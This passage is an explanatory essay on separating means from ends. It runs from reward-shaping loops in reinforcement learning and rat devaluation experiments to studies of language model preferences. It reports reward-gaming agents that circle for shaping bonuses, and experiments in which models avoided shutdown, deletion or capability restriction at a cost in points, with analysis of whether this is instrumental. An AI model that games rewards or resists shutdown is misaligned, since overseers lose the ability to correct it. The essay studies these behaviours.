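In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each circle, it collected rewards while approaching the goal and lost none while riding away. Marklund and colleagues write that it circled the goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm, as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy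 invariance under reward transformations*, write that it circled its starting point.

An agent in a boat-racing game fell into a similar loop. It got points for hitting targets along the course, and it went round hitting the same targets without ever finishing the lap. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

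Klassen's slides reduce the bicycle example to a few positions in a row. The agent gets −1 for every step, 100 for reaching the goal, and a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forwards followed by a step back then earns (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1. If the agent repeats this for long enough, it will earn more than it could by reaching the goal. Taking away 3 for each step back solves the problem, because the pair of steps then earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, which is the right total for two wasted steps.

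Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this solution. The programmer gives each state a credit, called its *potential* and written Φ. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it gets a bonus for the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less. If later rewards count in full, γ is 1 and the bonus is just Φ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent that stays where it is then gets Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. If it goes from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a*, its bonuses are:

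[Φ(b) − Φ(a)] + [Φ(c) − Φ(b)] + [Φ(a) − Φ(c)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the bonuses around any cycle cancel.

We can apply this to the three-state model, using the values of the states as their potentials.

| Step | True reward | Bonus for the change in potential |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Common to instrumental | 0 | +18.6 |
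| Instrumental to terminal | −1 | +1.2 |
| Terminal to common | 20 | −19.8 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 0 |

The bonuses for a full cycle add up to 0, so the agent still averages 19/102 if it completes the cycle and −1 if it stays in the instrumental state. When a small share of these values was part of the reward for being in a state, the agent got trapped. Using the values as potentials leaves the best policy unchanged and gives the agent a large bonus as soon as it reaches the instrumental state. Klassen points out that the true values would be ideal potentials, because the agent would have almost nothing left to learn about the distant future.

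Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based bonuses never change which policies are best, and that any other kind of bonus may do so unless we know more about the environment. Their result applies to discounted rewards and tasks that eventually end. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) gives a related method for agents that maximise average reward, as in the three-state model.

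With discounting, an agent may get a bonus for staying in one state, but this gives it no reason to stay. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a state has a potential of −10. Staying there earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step, and the discounted sum of these bonuses over infinitely many steps is 10. Every other policy that starts from this state also collects a discounted total of 10. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that single steps in a loop may earn a positive bonus although looping never gives an advantage.

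Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several simple learning methods, potential-based bonuses have the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. The programmer's credit for a means therefore acts like an initial belief about what the means will lead to. The agent can correct this belief if it is false, and its goal stays the same.

The guarantee depends on the potentials staying fixed during training. Bahrpeyma notes that many recent methods revise their bonuses as the agent learns. These bonuses can still be safe if each one compares the new potential of the state the agent enters with the old potential of the state it leaves, but many methods don't use this form.

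### Separating goals from beliefs

Potential-based shaping wouldn't help Alice's assistant, because it requires someone to specify the true reward separately from the bonuses. The assistant starts from her choices, which already mix the two.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge an action by its *advantage*, which is zero for the best action available and negative for any worse one. An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward will still choose the best policy, because the advantage is the true reward plus the expected change in value, minus a constant. Using the advantage as the reward is therefore a case of potential-based shaping. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

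This approach also fails if the person has false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy imagine someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that if the robot moves off the left edge of a grid, it will reappear on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it goes left. A learner that models the grid correctly, and models her as having the same correct beliefs about it, will infer that she wants something at the left edge.

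Marklund and Van Roy propose that the learner estimate both her reward and her own view of each state's value. It can then conclude that she expects good things to follow from the left edge, without supposing that she wants the robot there for its own sake. They assume that some reward function represents her preferences between complete futures, and that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue. Under these assumptions, they proved that if a reward function and a value function together fit *all* her preferences between clips, the reward function correctly represents her goals. In their simulations, the method recovered the reward even when the choices were based on false beliefs.

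The learner still needs the right choices to learn from. When two single-step clips start from the same state, the reward for that state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the states that follow. No number of such comparisons can separate reward from value. Similarly, Alice's assistant can't learn why she eats vegetables by watching her choose them over ordinary ice cream every day. It would learn more by offering her ice cream she knows is equally healthy, since she would then pick vegetables only if she preferred them for some other reason, such as their taste.

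Even with better data, some error is likely to remain. Marklund and colleagues think it may be too difficult to separate means from ends perfectly. In the three-state model, about 6 per cent conflation is enough to trap the agent.

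## Rats and language models: testing whether a goal is terminal

To find out whether an agent wants X for its own sake or only as a means to Y, we can ask whether it would still pursue X if X no longer led to Y. This is a question about behaviour, so even someone who doubts that means and ends are distinct can ask it. *Means and Ends* (Gloor, 2015) applies this test to biodiversity, which people may value because it keeps ecosystems stable or helps science. Someone who thinks biodiversity also matters in itself can imagine a rare rodent species going extinct with no effect on anything else, and ask whether she would still mind.

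Rats can't do thought experiments, so psychologists have to change what X leads to, or make Y worthless.

### The pellets that made rats ill

A rat that presses a lever for food seems to be using the lever as a means of getting it. But for much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that a reward only strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this view, the rat presses because it is in front of the lever, not because it expects food.

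Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reported experiments that could separate the two explanations. Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006) describes the training. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn 50 sucrose pellets at one per press, then 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses. For some rats, the experimenters then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until those rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats also became ill, but not in connection with the pellets. Finally, the experimenters measured how often each group pressed the lever when it delivered nothing. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less.

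The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so these rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now brought something nasty. They must have combined two things they already knew, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are disgusting. The lack of food can't explain the difference between the groups, because neither group got any. For these rats, pressing was therefore a means of getting pellets.

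### When the rats keep pressing

Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others earned 500, at one per press, before half of each group learned to dislike the pellets. The rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it after earning 100 pellets, as before, but about as much after earning 500. When the lever started delivering pellets again, the 500-pellet rats with the aversion pressed less, which showed that they did dislike the pellets.

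The heavily trained rats may have kept pressing because they had come to want pressing for its own sake, as Mill's miser came to want money. They may also have kept pressing out of *habit*, in which a situation triggers a response without any thought of the result. Nelson gives the example of someone who enters a dark room and flicks the light switch even though it is broken. This person doesn't want to flick the switch and wouldn't cross the house to do it, whereas someone with a terminal goal of flicking switches would.

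Other experiments support the second explanation. Dickinson and others (1998) trained rats to press two levers for pellets, then also gave them sugar solution every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed the sugar. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed the delaying lever less, but rats that had earned 360 on each didn't distinguish between the two. Rats that wanted to press for its own sake could have moved more of their pressing to the other lever and got more sugar. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated part of the frontal cortex in heavily trained rats, the rats' pressing again depended on the value of the food. This suggests the habit had overridden their knowledge of what pressing was for, without erasing it.

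The test therefore has three possible results. If the agent stops pursuing X, then X was a means to Y. If it continues, X may be a terminal goal or a habit, and we can try to tell which by seeing whether the agent will find new ways to get X. (X could also be a means to something other than Y.)

It is less clear how much training it takes to form a habit. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats trained on several responses and rewards stayed sensitive to the value of the food even after extensive training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) found that rats were sensitive after eight days of training, but not after two or sixteen.

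### Has Y really lost its value?

Making Y worthless has no effect on an agent that hasn't noticed the change. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single session with sugar solution as the reward, half the rats were injected with lithium chloride at once. The other half were injected six hours later, which was too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected at once performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much.

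In a second experiment, all the rats got the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. That half performed the first action less than the others did. It seems that a rat may need to experience its new dislike of the sugar before the dislike affects the first action. An observer who hadn't let the rats taste the sugar again, and who watched only the first action, might have taken it for a habit or a terminal goal.

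A related problem in experiments on people is that an action that looks like a habit may still serve a goal. Some participants learned to press keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Many kept pressing the key for that snack, possibly because they wanted to earn food to eat later. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) used money instead, so that one of the rewards became a loss. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Extra training made no difference, and most students adjusted their behaviour. Those who didn't were more likely not to have understood that the reward had become a loss.

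*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* also found no effect of extra training in people. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests this may be because human habits take weeks or months of repetition to become measurably stronger.

### Why watching is not enough

Adams and Dickinson had to interfere with the food because no amount of watching the rats press the lever could have shown them why the rats did it. Alice's assistant had the same problem with her vegetables. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, have made this limit precise.

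In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the whole class of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. The class always has more than one member. For example, it includes any function that gives every state the same reward, because all behaviour is then equally good. Ng and Russell picked the reward function that made the observed behaviour stand out most from the alternatives, but the others in the class fit that behaviour equally well.

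We might hope to learn more from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes, since it should make costly mistakes less often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents of this kind. They proved that we can pick any number *v* for each state and still find a reward function that explains the agent's behaviour exactly:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

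Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, λ measures how random its choices are, and γ is the discount factor. The last two terms have the same form as a potential-based bonus with the signs reversed. With this reward function, *v* is the value of each state, so the agent's behaviour in one environment doesn't determine which states it values.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With ten states and four actions, the reward function contains 40 numbers. The probabilities of the four actions in a state must add up to 1, so the agent's behaviour gives us only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. That leaves ten unknowns, one for each state.

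For example, suppose a rat chooses once between pressing a lever and resting, and if it presses, the food arrives one step later. The table shows how much better pressing is than resting for three possible rats.

| What the rat wants | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | Lever disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, worth 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Pressing, worth 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Food, worth 5, and pressing, worth 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

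When γ is 0.9, all three rats press equally often. If they care less about the future, or know that the lever no longer works, they behave differently from one another. Cao and colleagues proved that we can generally work out agents' rewards, apart from a constant that affects no choice, if we observe agents with the same rewards but two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments.

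The proof assumes that a reward depends only on the present state and action. If the reward could also depend on the next state, adding a potential-based bonus would not change the best behaviour in any environment, so changing the environment would not reveal the bonus.

A known deadline can also help. An action on the last step has no time to lead to anything else, so the agent's choice depends only on what it wants at that moment and any reward for how things end. If everything ended right after the press, the first rat in the table would have no reason to press. Cao and colleagues showed that observing how an agent's behaviour changes as a deadline approaches can be enough to identify its rewards, provided that the rewards stay the same over time and the agent's actions affect its path in enough different ways.

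All these results assume that the agent acts to get some reward. A heavily trained rat violates that assumption, so a learner that made it might infer that the rat enjoys pressing levers.

### Starting states and final states

Unlike rats, language models can answer questions about what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of written outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They used the choices to estimate the utility each model assigned to each outcome.

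They then tested whether models value some states for what they lead to. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. For example, the first starting state might have a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good final state, and the second a 20 per cent chance. If a model values the starting states only as means, and gives the good final state a utility of 10 and the bad one 0, it should give the starting states utilities of 7 and 2.

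For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues fitted rewards for the final states to best explain all four of the model's utilities. They called the remaining mismatch the *instrumentality loss*, which was much smaller for larger models. When they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, the loss stayed high, so a good fit was not automatic.

This is evidence that larger models' preferences follow the usual links between causes and effects. But the results would be the same if a model assigned the two starting states utilities of exactly 7 and 2 for their own sake. It might have learned these utilities from texts by people who value the states as means. To rule this out, we could tell the model that the first starting state no longer leads to the good outcome, and see whether the utility it assigns to that state falls.

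### The final round

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tried to break a link of this kind. They had eight models play a game in which each picked 1, 2 or 3, scored that many points, and was told to score as many as possible. In most versions, the model was also told that picking 3 would have a bad consequence for it, such as shutdown, deletion or the loss of some capabilities, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, it was told that picking 2 would earn it free time. They asked each question 50 times at each level. In 26 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, they found no trade-off between points and the consequence.

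A model that avoids shutdown in this game may do so as an end in itself, or only to score more points later. To distinguish these goals, Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the experiment but told the model that this was the final round. If the model was avoiding shutdown only to score points in later rounds, it should now pick 3 regardless of the threat.

The table shows how strongly two of the models responded. A negative coefficient means the model picked 3 less often as the threat grew.

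| Model | Threat | Original game | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Capability restriction | −0.20 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5 | Deletion | −0.37 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | Shutdown | −0.29 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Capability restriction | −0.72 | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deletion | −1.72 | −1.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shutdown | −1.70 | −1.20 |

All of these effects were statistically significant except GPT-5's response to capability restriction in the final round. Mikaelson and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 avoided capability restriction because the restriction would affect future performance, but that its responses to deletion and shutdown were not purely instrumental. They took Gemini's persistent responses as evidence against the instrumental explanation.

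The evidence about GPT-5 is weak. Each extra level of capability restriction cut the odds that it would pick 3 by about 18 per cent in the original game and 15 per cent in the final round. The effect probably lost significance because the final round had only 10 answers per level instead of 50. With so few answers, even an unchanged coefficient of −0.20 would have given a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The coefficient for deletion changed more than three times as much as the one for capability restriction, from −0.37 to −0.23, but stayed significant because it was larger to begin with.

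The original instructions also never mentioned later rounds. If the models already assumed they would pick only one number, telling them the round was the last would not change what they expected, just as the injection alone didn't change the rats' first action.

Gemini's responses don't show that survival is a terminal goal for it either. Deletion would also stop a model from doing anything outside the game, so avoiding it could still be a means to other goals. The responses could also resemble habits, if training taught the model to avoid anything described as deletion. GPT-4o's behaviour fits this idea better than it fits a plan to score points. In the final round it became more sensitive to human oversight, which doesn't threaten its score. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a trained aversion may explain this.

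Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several studies in 2026 looked for other evidence of what models want.

### Do stated preferences show goals?

In *Utility Engineering* and *Beyond Mimicry*, the models' choices had no consequences for them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticised both studies for this in *AI Revealed Preferences*, and made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, it usually preferred the shorter one more strongly for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference.

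This is better evidence of a stable tendency to choose, but it doesn't show why the model chooses as it does. A model might avoid a long sorting task for its own sake, or because it expects to make mistakes. We could test this by promising to correct any mistakes and seeing whether its choice changes.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the idea that if a model really wants Y, it should work harder at X when X leads to Y. They first estimated the preferences of seven models about matters such as government policies and whose lives to save. The estimates correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices. The researchers then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that if a model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

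Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time. The sponsor did have some effect, since the models did worse work when it promised to fund something harmful. The models' stated preferences were consistent, but didn't function as goals in these tasks. The models may have treated good work as required whatever the prize, so the same preferences might still matter when a model has more freedom to decide what to do.

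In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) argue that asking a model is unlikely to be informative, because it may repeat patterns from its training. Their experiment is closer to the one with the rats. They changed the internal activity of seven models so that one of two meaningless "zones" became associated with a positive or negative state, then stopped interfering and let the models choose a zone. The models tended to choose a zone associated with a positive state and avoid one associated with a negative state. Part of the effect occurred because the interference changed what the models wrote about each zone, which influenced their later choices.

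Berg and Kaiser also gave a model tools to change its own internal state. The model didn't tend to give itself a positive state, but it regularly removed a negative one that they had imposed. A fixed response to a familiar situation wouldn't easily explain this, because the model was using a new means to change its state. But the model may have wanted to remove the negative state only because that state interfered with its work. Berg and Kaiser could test this by imposing a negative state that doesn't affect the model's work and seeing whether the model still removes it.
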